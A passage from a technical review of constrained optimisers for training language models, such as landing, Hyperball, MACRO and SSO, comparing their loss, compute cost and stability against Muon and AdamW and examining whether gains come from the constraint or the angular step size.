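The optimiser lowers the learning rate η whenever this would exceed a chosen limit ε. For weights exactly on the manifold, the largest safe η is √ε/m, and Ablin and Peyré's rule has the same form there. With their ε = 0.5 and m = 1, any η up to 0.71 is safe, so the rule rarely lowers it. But the guarantee is loose, allowing singular values between 0.71 and 1.22.

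Ablin and Peyré prove that landing converges if the learning rate decreases suitably. At best, the smallest squared tangent gradient found in k steps shrinks as k^(−1/3), compared with 1/k for gradient descent with a retraction. With a fixed learning rate, they prove only that the weights get close to the manifold and to a stationary point. Later work improved on this. According to *An Inexact Riemannian Gradient Descent Algorithm on the Stiefel Manifold* (2026), landing with stochastic gradients has convergence guarantees comparable to those of the corresponding retraction methods. *Local Linear Convergence of Infeasible Optimization with Orthogonal Constraints* (2024) shows that, near a minimum, the error shrinks by a constant factor per step.

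### Speed and accuracy against retractions

Ablin and Peyré found that a landing update ran about eight times faster on a GPU than a gradient step with a standard retraction, which needs a matrix inverse, square root, exponential or QR decomposition. They also proved that no polynomial can be an exact retraction, so a method that uses only matrix products will have some error.

The gain was smaller for complete training runs. Landing was about 50% faster than retraction methods both on LeNet5, a small digit-recognition network, with batches of 4 images and on ResNet-18 with batches of 128. On LeNet5, the advantage shrank as the batches grew, because computing the gradients then took most of the time.

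Landing also finished closer to the manifold than the exponential and Cayley retractions. Those retractions multiply W by a nearly orthogonal matrix, which leaves earlier rounding errors in place, while landing's pull towards the manifold removes them. To test this, Ablin and Peyré added small random errors to a 100×100 identity matrix and took one step with η = 0.3 and κ = 1. They report that landing reduced the error about tenfold when the gradient was small, although the update formula implies a factor of only 2.5. Projection removed nearly all of the error.

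Projection was so slow on a GPU in 2021 that Ablin and Peyré left it out of their neural-network experiments. Polynomial approximations have since made it much cheaper. The OrthMuon algorithm in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* replaces the inverse square root in the polar retraction with a fourth-order Taylor polynomial. The formulas give this comparison for a 4,096×1,024 matrix and a tangent step of spectral norm 0.1:

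| Correction | Operations (billions) | Remaining violation |
|---|---|---|
| Landing pull, κ = 1 | 17 | about 0.05 (steady state) |
| Fourth-order polynomial retraction | 24 | at most 5 × 10⁻¹¹, before rounding |

Muon's own matrix sign takes 97 billion operations, much more than either correction, so landing now saves little compared with a good retraction. OrthMuon ran at 98% of Muon's speed on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, but that run constrained each row separately to unit length, so the polynomial acted on single numbers. The run therefore didn't measure the slowdown for large orthogonal matrices.

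### Separating the pull from the learning rate

In the original landing method, lowering the learning rate also weakens the pull. Landom has the same weakness, so Zeng and colleagues also propose Landom+, which gives the pull its own fixed strength ρ:

W ← W − ηΩW − ρW(WᵀW − I),

where Ω is the matrix sign of the averaged skew-symmetric gradients. The drift now balances at about η²/(2ρ) instead of η/(2κ). With κ = 1 and ρ = 0.4, a value from their experiments, the approximate violations are:

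| Learning rate η | Landom | Landom+ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.000125 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.00000125 |

The convergence proofs are consistent with this estimate. With noisy gradients and suitable settings for a run of T steps, the bound on the tangent gradient shrinks as T^(−1/4) for both methods. If training starts on the manifold, the average violation falls as T^(−3/4) for Landom and as T^(−3/2) for Landom+.

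A pull of 0.4 is 80% of a full Newton–Schulz iteration, which corresponds to 0.5. Landom+ is therefore close to a method that takes a tangent step and then applies an approximate retraction that takes little compute. *An Inexact Riemannian Gradient Descent Algorithm on the Stiefel Manifold* arrives at a similar method by starting with a retraction and reducing it to one Newton–Schulz iteration.

In Zeng and colleagues' tests on principal component analysis with noisy gradients, Landom approached a stationary point faster than ordinary landing and several retraction methods with the same amount of computation. Across their experiments, which included neural networks with orthogonal weights, Landom+ kept the weights closer to the manifold and remained competitive in optimisation performance and the amount of computation it needed.

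Other extensions are more specialised. *Distributed Retraction-Free and Communication-Efficient Optimization on the Stiefel Manifold* (2025) compresses the data that computers exchange during training, without changing landing's asymptotic convergence rate. *Retraction-Free Nonsmooth Optimization on the Stiefel Manifold* (2026) handles losses with kinks and sets the step sizes of the two terms separately. *A second-order method landing on the Stiefel manifold via Newton–Schulz iteration* (Xiong, Gao and Absil, 2026) uses curvature information to converge quadratically near a solution. This helps when a problem needs high accuracy, but gradient noise would usually hide the benefit in network training.

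### When a small violation matters

If the constraint is meant to keep a layer well conditioned, singular values between 0.98 and 1.03 work about as well as values of exactly one. A single projection after training can remove the remaining violation. Zeng and colleagues do something similar in their benchmark problems, where they project a copy of the weights to evaluate the loss and leave the training run unchanged.

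Small violations matter more in a Lipschitz bound, because the simplest such bound multiplies the spectral norms of all the layers. If each norm is 1.025 instead of 1, the bound rises by 28% over 10 layers and almost twelvefold over 100. With the Landom+ drift at η = 0.01, the bound rises by only 0.6% over 100 layers.

A certificate for a finished network depends only on its final weights, so constraint violations during training do not invalidate it if the designer measures the norms afterwards. An unfinished power iteration is unsuitable for this because it can underestimate the norms. A safe upper bound on each layer's spectral norm is √(1 + ‖WᵀW − I‖_F), which takes one large matrix product to compute.

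Some uses need a guarantee throughout training. Newhouse and colleagues give the example of differentially private training, which protects individual training examples by adding calibrated noise. The noise would have to be calibrated to the largest norms that the method permits, not the typical ones. Landing with ε = 0.5 permits a norm of 1.22 per layer, which multiplies to 7.6 over 10 layers. Exact Muon updates with λ = 0.1 satisfy their limit at every step, but that limit is 10 per layer, which multiplies to 10¹⁰ over 10 layers.

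## Do constrained optimisers train language models better, and at what cost?

Constrained optimisers usually train language models to a slightly lower loss than Muon with weight decay. The gain is often about 0.01, and tuning the decay more carefully can remove some of it. The loss has not differed consistently between optimisers that take an ordinary step and then project the weights and those that take a tangent step. Finding the best tangent direction takes more compute, because it requires several matrix sign computations per step instead of one.

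### Three optimisers on a sphere

Much of the evidence comes from three optimisers published in 2026. All three hold each weight matrix at a fixed norm R, so those matrices need no weight decay. The optimisers differ in how they handle the part of a step that would change the norm.

Hyperball, which Wen and colleagues published in June, leaves that part in place until the end of the step. With N(X) = X/‖X‖_F, its update is

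W ← R·N(W − ηR·N(u)),

where u is Muon's update in MuonH and Adam's in AdamH. The radius R is the matrix's own norm at the start of training. The initial entries have standard deviation 1/√d_in, so R is close to √d_out, or 32 for a matrix with 1,024 outputs. Wen and colleagues constrain only the matrices in the attention and feed-forward layers. They leave the token embeddings (the vectors that represent word fragments) and the normalisation gains unconstrained, because the size of these parameters can carry information.

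MACRO, which An and colleagues published in May, first removes the radial component of the momentum M. On the Frobenius sphere its step is

Φ = M − (⟨M, W⟩/R²)W,

O = msign(Φ),

W ← R·N(W − ηR·N(O)).

The last line is the same as Hyperball's update, so MACRO differs from MuonH essentially in the first line. On the spectral sphere, N instead divides by the spectral norm, and MACRO removes (uᵀMv)uvᵀ from the momentum, where u and v are the top singular vectors of W.

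An and colleagues measured how much of the removed component the matrix sign reintroduces. In a 330-million-parameter model, the values were about 0.001 to 0.01, compared with about 0.0001 for methods that solve the tangent problem with an inner loop. They also proved that, with noisy gradients, the smallest tangent gradient found in T steps shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/4). The proof assumes a smooth surface, but the spectral sphere is not smooth where the two largest singular values are equal.

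The Spectral Sphere Optimizer (SSO), which Xie and colleagues published in January, looks for the best tangent direction on the spectral sphere. It solves

maximise ⟨M, Φ⟩ subject to ‖Φ‖₂ = 1 and uᵀΦv = 0,

and then subtracts ηRΦ from the weights. As on the Stiefel manifold, the solution is the matrix sign of an altered momentum, Φ = msign(M + λuvᵀ). Here the unknown is a single number λ and not a whole symmetric matrix. As λ rises, uᵀΦv never falls and goes from −1 to 1, so the optimiser can find an interval that contains the root and keep halving it. Every trial value of λ takes one matrix sign. In Xie and colleagues' runs, finding the interval took fewer than two trials and the halving took five to seven on average. With λ fixed at zero, the method becomes MuonSphere, which takes an ordinary Muon step and rescales the weights.

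A small example shows how much the search can gain. Let W = diag(1, 0.25), which lies on the spectral sphere of radius one, and let the gradient have rows (0.25, 3) and (1, −1). This gradient is perpendicular to W, as it would be if the loss did not depend on the scale of W. The table gives first-order results per unit of learning rate, after each method has divided the weights by their spectral norm:

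| Method | Fall in loss | Distance moved (spectral norm) | Fall per unit of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuonSphere | 4.19 | 1.16 | 3.62 |
| MACRO | 4.18 | 1.13 | 3.69 |
| SSO | 4.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

SSO's direction lowers the loss 8% to 11% more per unit of distance than the other methods' directions. At the same learning rate, however, SSO lowers the loss least, because the other methods move the weights further. The final division doesn't undo their progress, since rescaling W doesn't change the loss.

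SSO's tangent condition also controls only the largest singular value. If the second largest is 0.99R, a step with η = 0.02 can raise it to 1.01R, and the optimiser must then shrink the whole matrix by 1%. Tangent steps are supposed to avoid such first-order corrections. Muon tends to keep singular values similar in size, so several may well lie near the limit.

### Hyperball against weight decay

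Wen and colleagues designed Hyperball after earlier work found that the advantage of Muon and similar optimisers over AdamW shrinks from about 30% to about 10% as models and datasets grow. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount of data, a common guideline of about 20 tokens per parameter. They also fitted a curve to AdamW's loss at different amounts of data to estimate how many tokens AdamW would need to match each result.

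By this measure, Muon with weight decay gave a speedup of about 10% over AdamW, and MuonH gave 20% to 30%, with larger gains in longer runs. The paper's abstract describes the 20–30% as a gain over "weight decay baselines", but it is also measured against AdamW. Dividing 1.2 and 1.3 by 1.1 gives MuonH a speedup of roughly 9% to 18% over Muon with weight decay.

Hyperball also made the best learning rate more predictable. Wen and colleagues varied the depth from 4 to 512 layers and, separately, the width from 128 to 2,048, training each model on 10 billion tokens. The best learning rate varied by a factor of 2 to 4 for AdamW and Muon with decay, but by only about 1.4 for AdamH and MuonH. Neighbouring learning rates in the sweep differed by a factor of √2, so the best rate for AdamH and MuonH moved by one grid point, the smallest change the experiment could detect.

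The gain over Muon almost disappears on the public nanoGPT optimisation benchmark, which fixes a small language model and its data and counts training steps. The table gives the steps and the average validation loss at that point (NorMuon is a variant of Muon):

| Base optimiser | With weight decay | With Hyperball |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 5,625 steps, loss 3.2790 | 4,875 steps, loss 3.2741 |
| Muon | 3,325 steps, loss 3.2790 | 3,325 steps, loss 3.2782 |
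| NorMuon | 3,250 steps, loss 3.2789 | 3,250 steps, loss 3.2778 |

Adam needs 13% fewer steps with Hyperball. Muon and NorMuon need the same number of steps with or without it, but finish with a loss about 0.001 lower when they use it. Participants had tuned the Muon baseline for this benchmark, and the AdamW result comes from a single run.

Wen and colleagues compared the constraint with weight decay by training a 130-million-parameter model on 1 to 128 billion tokens, using the best learning rate for each training length. MuonH, which uses the constraint, had a lower loss than Muon with weight decay at every length. The fitted loss curves level off at 3.065 for MuonH and 3.079 for Muon with decay.

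The largest model in the Hyperball experiments had 8 billion parameters and was trained on 159 billion tokens. MuonH finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, but the team chose both sets of hyperparameters by hand. There was no Muon run at this size, so the comparison can't separate Hyperball's contribution from Muon's.

### Tangent steps against projection

The closest controlled test of tangent steps against projection is in An and colleagues' paper. They trained models of three sizes on 40 tokens per parameter, with five random seeds for each result. They also extended MuonH to the spectral sphere, where it is nearly the same method as MuonSphere, and extended SSO's inner search to the Frobenius sphere, calling the result FSO. The table gives validation perplexity:

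| Optimiser | 240M | 600M | 1.2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon with weight decay | 20.72 | 15.37 | 12.99 |
| *Frobenius sphere* | | | |
| MuonH (projection) | 20.55 | 15.23 | 12.92 |
| MACRO (tangent momentum) | 20.58 | 15.29 | 12.85 |
| FSO (inner search) | 20.98 | 15.33 | – |
| *Spectral sphere* | | | |
| MuonH (projection) | 20.63 | 15.33 | 12.88 |
| MACRO (tangent momentum) | 20.50 | 15.30 | 12.90 |
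| SSO (inner search) | 20.59 | 15.32 | – |

MuonH and MACRO each win three of the six comparisons. On the Frobenius sphere, projection is ahead at the two smaller sizes and the tangent method at the largest. On the spectral sphere, the order is reversed at every size. The largest difference, a perplexity of 20.63 against 20.50, is only about 0.006 in loss. The two methods' average losses over the three Frobenius comparisons are almost identical.

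The comparison is unusually clean because both methods in each pair ended up with the same learning rate and radius. Several of the differences are larger than the variation between seeds, which was mostly around 0.01 in perplexity, so they may be real for these settings. But the learning rates in the sweep were a factor of two apart, and the learning rate affects perplexity much more than the seed does. For MACRO on the Frobenius sphere at 240M, a separate sweep gave perplexities of 20.82, 20.54 and 21.38 at learning rates of 0.008, 0.016 and 0.032. A slightly better learning rate for one method could therefore reverse any of these rankings.

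Solving the tangent problem more accurately didn't help. SSO was no better than MACRO on the same sphere at either size, and FSO was worse than ordinary Muon at 240M. An and colleagues stopped the search at a tolerance of 0.001, five times looser than Xie and colleagues' setting, and give the maximum number of inner iterations as 8 in one place and 20 in another. A more careful implementation might do somewhat better.

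MACRO also beat Muon at every size on both spheres, but Muon's weight decay was fixed at 0.1. When An and colleagues tuned Muon's decay and learning rate together at 240M, its perplexity fell to 20.58, the same as MACRO's on the Frobenius sphere and slightly worse than MACRO's 20.50 on the spectral sphere. They did not repeat this sweep for the larger models, so MACRO's advantage there may also be partly due to tuning. The constrained optimisers have no weight decay to tune, and adding a decay of 0.1 to MuonH or MACRO changed the loss of a 330-million-parameter model by at most 0.001.

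Neither the Frobenius sphere nor the spectral sphere is consistently better. An and colleagues write that the Frobenius constraint performed better at all three sizes, but in their table MACRO's spectral version did better at 240M. For MuonH, the Frobenius sphere was better at the two smaller sizes and the spectral sphere at the largest.

Tighter constraints seem to be less useful. Yufei Gu and Zeke Xie's optimiser Mano, from January 2026, constrains weights to oblique manifolds, which fix the length of every row or every column separately. An and colleagues credit Mano with competitive pretraining results but did not include it in their comparison. They ran MACRO with oblique constraints, and the loss was higher than on the Frobenius sphere at every learning rate they tried. The spectral norms and the largest row norms followed similar paths under both constraints, so the Frobenius sphere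 already controlled them. At the highest learning rate, however, it let the largest column norm grow, which the column constraint prevents. Shi and colleagues' optimiser Pion is stricter still because it fixes every singular value, and it finished slightly behind Muon in its largest run.

### The cost of the inner search

Utilisation is the share of a processor's peak speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic. An and colleagues timed the optimisers on a 240-million-parameter model, using plain code on H100 graphics processors. Xie and colleagues timed a 1.7-billion-parameter model on newer B200 processors, using optimised code in Megatron, Nvidia's framework for training models across many processors.

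| Optimiser | Plain code, seconds per step | Plain code, utilisation | Megatron, seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | – | – | 6.73 |
| Muon | 0.631 | 39.68% | 6.88 |
| MuonH, Frobenius | 0.616 | 40.67% | – |
| MACRO, Frobenius | 0.641 | 39.06% | – |
| FSO | 1.209 | 20.72% | – |
| MuonH, spectral (MuonSphere in Megatron) | 0.686 | 36.48% | 6.95 |
| MACRO, spectral | 0.712 | 35.15% | – |
| SSO | 1.745 | 14.35% | 7.67 |

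MACRO on the Frobenius sphere is only 1.6% slower than Muon. On either sphere, it takes about 4% longer per step than MuonH because it projects the momentum. This difference is uncertain, since MuonH was 2.5% faster than Muon despite doing more work. The spectral versions are slower because they need power iteration to find the top singular vectors.

SSO takes almost three times as long as Muon in plain code but only 11% longer in Megatron. Xie and colleagues' first version took 10.9 seconds per step, and they reduced this by 30%. They gave each processor whole matrices, balanced the load, and chose the fastest matrix-sign routine for each matrix size. The singular vectors change slowly during training, so the optimiser also starts each power iteration from the previous step's result. The larger batch probably helps too, because the optimiser's own work does not grow with the batch. Each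 step processed about four million tokens, compared with one million in An and colleagues' runs.

The two sets of timings are therefore compatible, and in both the inner search accounts for most of the extra time. In Megatron, MuonSphere is 1% slower than Muon, and the search adds another 10%.

### What SSO gained from its search

Xie and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. Muon reached AdamW's final loss of 2.588 in 12% fewer steps, and SSO reached it in 19% fewer. SSO's slower steps cancel its advantage over Muon. Each SSO step takes 14% longer than an AdamW step, while a Muon step takes 2% longer, so SSO reaches the same loss in about 92% of AdamW's time and Muon in about 90%. All the optimisers used a learning rate chosen for AdamW. This was half the best value for Muon and SSO, and a higher one might have changed both savings.

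The benchmark results also suggest that the search added little to the constraint. Average accuracy on eight standard tasks was 54.75% for AdamW, 55.26% for Muon, 56.19% for MuonSphere and 56.35% for SSO. Projection alone gave about 85% of SSO's improvement over Muon. The remaining 0.16 points are too small to mean much, and MuonSphere beat SSO on three of the tasks. Xie and colleagues recommend MuonSphere when saving compute is the priority.

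SSO also did well in harder tests of stability. One test used a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small router network sends each token to a few of many subnetworks called experts. The model had 8 billion parameters, with about 1 billion active for each token. SSO reached the lowest loss of the four optimisers and distributed the tokens most evenly between the experts, while AdamW's distribution had frequent spikes. SSO also had the lowest loss and the fewest fluctuations on a 200-layer model. In the 1.7-billion-parameter run, some measures of activation size were about 100 times as large under AdamW as under the spectral optimisers. Muon's activations drifted only slightly, so most of that difference comes from Muon's updates rather than the constraint.

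The choice of blocks also mattered. Training software often stores the attention layer's query, key and value matrices as one large matrix. Xie and colleagues found that constraining each attention head's part separately gave a clear improvement, larger than that from any other split they tried.

### Learning rates at larger scale

*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization*, from March 2026, tests whether MuonH keeps its advantage as models grow. The paper disputes the claim that Hyperball's learning rate transfers across depth without adjustment. In most language models, each layer scales its output by a factor α and adds it to a running sum. If the weights in each of L layers change by a fraction η, the sum can change by about Lαη. With α = 1/√L, this is η√L, so the learning rate must fall in proportion to 1/√L to keep the change constant across depths.

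The experiments support adjusting for depth. When width and depth grew together without the adjustment, the best learning rate fell from 0.016 at 8 layers to 0.008 at 24 layers. With both parts of the adjustment, the scaling factor and the lower learning rate, the best base learning rate stayed between 0.014 and 0.016. The lowest losses were about the same with and without the adjustment, so it saves tuning but doesn't improve the best achievable result.

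The derivation is harder to reconcile with Wen and colleagues' sweep. It implies that going from 4 to 512 layers should lower the best learning rate by a factor of 11 or more, but they found a factor of only 1.4. Their models had a fixed width of 128 and a different arrangement of normalisation layers. The derivation also describes the worst case, in which the changes in all layers add up, but in practice some may cancel.

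The paper combines the depth rule with a rule for training length and calls the combination HyperP. On a 208-million-parameter model, the best learning rate was proportional to T^(−0.32), where T is the number of training tokens. Training on 16 times as many tokens therefore lowers the best rate to about 41% of its original value.

At the smallest size, with learning rate and decay tuned, Muon reached a loss of 2.479 and MuonH 2.475. The differences grew across a series of models from 208 million to 3.8 billion parameters. Each method was tuned only at the smallest size and then followed its scaling rules. At the largest budget, about 6×10²¹ arithmetic operations, Muon would have needed 1.58 times as much compute to match MuonH with HyperP. But MuonH without HyperP did worse than Muon, which could have matched it with 0.70 times as much compute.

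No optimiser was tuned again at the larger sizes, so these results compare complete recipes. If the rules used to adjust Muon's learning rate and decay suit it less well than HyperP suits MuonH, the factor of 1.58 overstates the benefit of the constraint. The failure of plain MuonH is more informative because it shows that fixing the norms alone does not give a good learning rate for a large model, and that the harm from a wrong learning rate can outweigh the benefit of the constraint.

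HyperP kept training stable in mixture-of-experts models with up to 13.3 billion parameters. Six warning signs of instability, including the size of layer outputs and the share of extreme activations, stayed bounded and did not worsen as the models grew.

### Further tests with a trainable scale

*Curvature-Conditioned Multiscale Momentum with Sphere Constraints for LLM Pretraining* (Zhu, Fang and colleagues, August 2026) compared MuonH and SSO with its own sphere method, MuonS. MuonS writes each matrix as W = rŴ, keeps Ŵ on a Frobenius sphere, and trains the scale r separately. It removes the radial component from each gradient before adding the gradient to the momentum, and again after the matrix sign, whereas MACRO removes it only before the matrix sign. MuonH, SSO and MuonS all beat Muon with weight decay, and MuonS had the lowest loss. Zhu and colleagues credit the trainable scale, which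 lets different layers settle at different norms.

Their dense models had up to 1.4 billion parameters and trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, five times the Chinchilla amount. Adding a second, slowly decaying momentum to MuonS lowered its loss by about 0.02, to about 0.03 below Muon's. The constraint and trainable scale therefore account for about 0.01 of the improvement over Muon. This agrees with An and colleagues' table, where MuonH's advantage over Muon corresponds to 0.005 to 0.009 in loss.

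In the same experiments, omitting parallel transport made a negligible difference for ordinary momentum (μ = 0.95) but raised the loss significantly for slow momentum (μ = 0.999). A gradient's contribution to the momentum halves after about 14 steps at μ = 0.95 and about 700 at μ = 0.999, and the weights may turn a long way in 700 steps. The tilt factor from the circle example, μ/(1 − μ), rises from 19 to 999. Most optimisers use only the faster momentum, which helps to explain why omitting parallel transport does not hurt MuonH.

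Zhu and colleagues also trained a 120-million-parameter model on 100 to 1,000 tokens per parameter. As the number of tokens increased, the best learning rate fell only from 0.01 to 0.007 for MuonS, but from 0.005 to 0.001 for Muon. With HyperP's exponent, the best rate for a sphere method would have fallen to about 0.005, so HyperP's rule may not carry over unchanged to other models and datasets.

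### Training with fewer normalisation layers

RMSNorm, the most common normalisation layer in current language models, can hide the effect of a weight constraint because its trainable gains compensate for it. When An and colleagues increased the radius of the spheres, the gains shrank. A fivefold change in radius moved the perplexity of a 600-million-parameter model by less than 0.04.

They then removed the standard RMSNorm layers from a 330-million-parameter model. Some normalisation without trainable gains remained, including a step inside the feed-forward layers. The validation losses were:

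| Learning rate | Muon | MACRO, Frobenius | MACRO, spectral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 2.912 | 2.901 | 2.820 |
| 0.005 | 2.849 | 2.825 | 2.768 |
| 0.007 | 2.823 | 2.787 | 2.747 |
| 0.01 | 2.813 | 2.758 | 2.739 |
| 0.03 | diverged | 2.781 | 2.819 |

The spectral sphere has a clearer advantage here than in the standard models, perhaps because it directly limits how much a layer can amplify its input. But Muon ran without weight decay in this test, so nothing restrained its weights, while An and colleagues tuned MACRO's radius over nine values. Muon with tuned weight decay would be a fairer baseline.

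The constraint cannot completely replace normalisation either. MACRO on the spectral sphere diverged at all three radii that An and colleagues tried with the usual feed-forward activation, which lacks the additional normalisation step. Even the best run without the standard normalisation layers had a loss of 2.739, compared with 2.715 for the same optimiser in a similar model that kept them.

### Training in 16-bit precision

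The largest difference between constrained training and ordinary Muon appeared when An and colleagues stored the weights, gradients and momentum in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that halves the memory. The format has so few digits that rounding erases any relative change below a threshold of between 0.2% and 0.4%, depending on the number. Near 1.5, for example, neighbouring numbers are 0.0078 apart, so adding 0.002 changes nothing and adding 0.004 has the effect of adding 0.0078.

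| Increase in validation loss from 16-bit storage | 240M | 600M |
|---|---|---|
| Muon with weight decay | 1.147 | 0.939 |
| MACRO, Frobenius | 0.017 | 0.024 |
| MACRO, spectral | 0.032 | 0.048 |

Muon's weight decay was lost to rounding. With a learning rate of 0.01 and λ = 0.1, it would shrink each weight by only 0.1% per step, which is below the rounding threshold, so the weights grew unchecked. After about 2,500 steps, one matrix had reached a Frobenius norm of about 129. Muon's updates were then only about 0.2% of the matrix's size, so rounding began to erase many of them too.

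With MACRO on the Frobenius sphere, the size of an update relative to the weights is the learning rate itself, 1.6% at its peak in the 240M run. Updates are lost only when the learning rate becomes very small near the end. An and colleagues model the weights and updates as random Gaussian numbers and estimate that the fraction of the update that survives is

1/√(1 + (τ/η)²), with τ = 1/510.

This gives 99% at η = 0.016, 86% at 0.0032 and 8% at the final value of 0.00016. The measured loss gap grew from 0.0007 to 0.017 between the last two points. Stopping the learning rate decay at 5% of the peak instead of 1% reduced the final gap to 0.012, as the explanation predicts.

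Rounding also affects how the optimiser should return the weights to the sphere. A tangent step with η = 0.016 lengthens them by only about 0.013%, and rounding would erase a correction that small if the code applied it directly to 16-bit weights. Dividing by the measured norm still works, because the extra length accumulates until the correction is large enough to change the rounded weights. Dividing by the theoretical value √(1 + η²), as in Bernstein's rule, would fail because rounding would erase the correction at every step.

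The test used one seed and neither of the usual remedies, which are to keep a 32-bit copy of the weights or to round up or down at random in proportion to the remainder. The result is therefore mainly relevant to training that can't spare the memory for a 32-bit copy. It also doesn't favour tangent steps over projection. An and colleagues did not run MuonH in 16-bit precision, but MuonH fixes the relative size of its updates in the same way and should be protected equally well.

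## Does the gain come from the constraint or from the step size it sets?

Fixing a matrix's norm also fixes how far each update turns it, so a constrained optimiser and an ordinary one take angular steps of different sizes even at the same learning rate. Three papers from July to September 2026 separate the effect of the constraint from that of the step size by giving both optimisers the same angular steps. The difference in loss between Muon with weight decay and MuonH, its Hyperball version, then almost disappears. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the step size, although the constraint is still a convenient way to set it.

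### Scale invariance

A loss L is scale-invariant in a weight matrix W if L(cW) = L(W) for every c > 0. A normalisation layer directly after the matrix makes the loss scale-invariant because it divides out c, so only the direction of W affects the loss. Differentiating the equation gives ∇L(cW) = ∇L(W)/c. Doubling the norm of W therefore halves the gradient, because the matrix has to move twice as far to turn through the same angle. Adam and Muon updates stay about the same size when the gradient shrinks, so they turn W through a smaller angle as its norm grows.

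Real transformers are only approximately scale-invariant, as Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*. Doubling a layer's last matrix doubles that layer's contribution to the running sum relative to the rest. In attention layers, the value and output matrices multiply each other, so scaling both by c scales the result by c². Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *HyperTransfer* that only the query and key matrices are exactly scale-invariant in a standard small GPT-2-style network. Trainable gains can compensate for a change of scale in some other matrices, but they take time to adjust. Theory alone therefore can't settle whether the angular step determines the loss.

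### How weight decay sets the angular step

Weight decay controls the angular step indirectly, through the norm R of the weights. Suppose that every update u has norm U and is perpendicular to the weights on average. The step W ← (1 − ηλ)W − ηu then changes R² to

(1 − ηλ)²R² + η²U².

Decay removes about 2ηλR², and the update adds η²U². The amount removed grows with R while the amount added stays the same, so the norm moves towards the value at which they balance:

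R ≈ U√(η/(2λ)).

At this norm, the angular step is

ηU/R ≈ √(2ηλ).

U has cancelled, and η and λ appear only as a product. Wen and colleagues extend the calculation to momentum, which lets the weights grow larger. For AdamW with momentum factor μ and gradients that are pure noise, the angular step becomes

√(2ηλ(1 − μ) / (1 + (1 − ηλ)μ)).

With μ = 0.9, the formulas give these values:

| Learning rate η | Weight decay λ | Product ηλ | Typical size of a weight | Angular step (radians) |
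|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.0004 | 0.071 | 0.0065 |
| 0.004 | 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.141 | 0.0065 |
| 0.004 | 0.2 | 0.0008 | 0.100 | 0.0092 |

Wen and colleagues trained a model with each of the first two settings. The training losses were nearly the same, but the query and key matrices that the researchers tracked had about twice the norm in the second run.

The balance takes time to develop, a delay that Hyperball doesn't have. With ηλ = 0.0004, the distance of R² from its equilibrium halves about every 870 steps, so the initial size of the weights has little effect by the end of a long run. Late in training, when the learning rate is very small, the norm changes too slowly to follow the schedule, and the angular step falls in proportion to η instead of √η.

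### Matching the steps of Muon and MuonH

MuonH often starts with a higher loss than Muon with weight decay but reaches a lower loss later. Xiao and colleagues first asked whether this happens because projection removes the radial part of each update. They separated the changes in the angular step into contributions from the learning-rate schedule, the weight norm, the update norm and the angle between weights and update. After the start of training, the schedule and the weight norm accounted for most of the change. The angle also has little effect in Wen and colleagues' noise model. For the first row of the table, the model gives a cosine of −0.06 between the weights and the update, which shortens the angular step by only about 0.2%.

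Xiao and colleagues then tested whether step size explains the difference. They ran MuonH on a dense language model and recorded its angular step relative to the update norm. Then they ran Muon with weight decay, using the rotation formula before every update to set the learning rate that would give the same value. They also did the reverse, matching MuonH's steps to Muon's. Without this matching, at a constant nominal learning rate, MuonH's weights rotated at a nearly constant speed, while Muon's rotation slowed rapidly as its weights grew. With matched steps, each optimiser reproduced the other's validation-loss curve "to a substantial degree", but Xiao and colleagues do not quantify the remaining gap.

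Liu and colleagues measured that gap on a model with 124 million parameters. They matched the ratio of learning rate to weight norm, with an adjustment for Hyperball's rescaled updates, and changed nothing else:

| Run with adapted learning rate | Run it imitates | Average gap in training loss |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW without weight decay | AdamW with λ = 0.1 | 0.0048 |
| Muon with weight decay | MuonH | 0.0012 (from step 7,500) |
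| MuonH | Muon with weight decay | 0.0025 |

The second row leaves out a short initial period when the curves differed more. Changing only the random seed moved the loss by 0.011 to 0.016 on average. This comparison favours the method somewhat, because matched runs shared their seeds and so were less likely to differ. However, the unmatched runs also shared their seeds, and their losses still diverged. The gap of 0.0012 is well below the 0.005 to 0.009 by which MuonH beat Muon in An and colleagues' experiments. Liu and colleagues' ratio leaves out the radial part of the update, which is further evidence that this part matters little.

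In another series, they forced the weight norm to follow a prescribed path and adjusted the learning rate to keep the ratio unchanged. The learning rate could rise, fall or oscillate while the angular step followed the same schedule. The average gap was below 0.005 in each of 26 such comparisons, which used AdamW, Muon and Signum on models with up to a billion parameters.

Letting the weights grow can improve the final loss, which suggests that a fixed norm is not valuable in itself. Liu and colleagues roughly matched the norm of a run with weight decay of 0.3 early in training, then made the norm grow faster. The final loss improved because the larger weights made the angular steps smaller at the end.

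They explain MuonH's slow start in similar terms. Large angular steps make faster progress but also add more noise, which hides the progress until the steps shrink. To test this, they fitted a formula for the loss to four runs without Hyperball and used the formula to predict the loss in two runs with Hyperball. The typical error was 0.021 when the formula used the ratio of learning rate to norm, and 0.251 when it used the learning rate alone.

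### What the matching leaves open

Liu and colleagues found that the match depends on the architecture. Their standard model normalises queries and keys and has trainable gains in its other normalisation layers. Removing the query and key normalisation raised the average gap from 0.0023 to 0.0052, and fixing the remaining gains raised it to 0.0184. Fixed gains make the network more nearly scale-invariant, yet the match got worse, so scale invariance can't fully explain why matching works. Trainable gains may help by adapting to changes in the weight norm, which would also explain why the match was worse when the norm oscillated quickly, but the mechanism is still unknown.

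Similar loss curves don't show that two networks have learned the same weights or will perform equally well on other tasks. They also don't show that both methods are equally stable at high learning rates or in low precision. To imitate weight decay, Liu and colleagues had to let AdamW's learning rate climb to about 0.04, more than 20 times the usual peak for that model. Xiao and colleagues tested only dense models, so their experiment doesn't show whether matching works as well in mixture-of-experts models.

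### When the two optimisers are exactly equivalent

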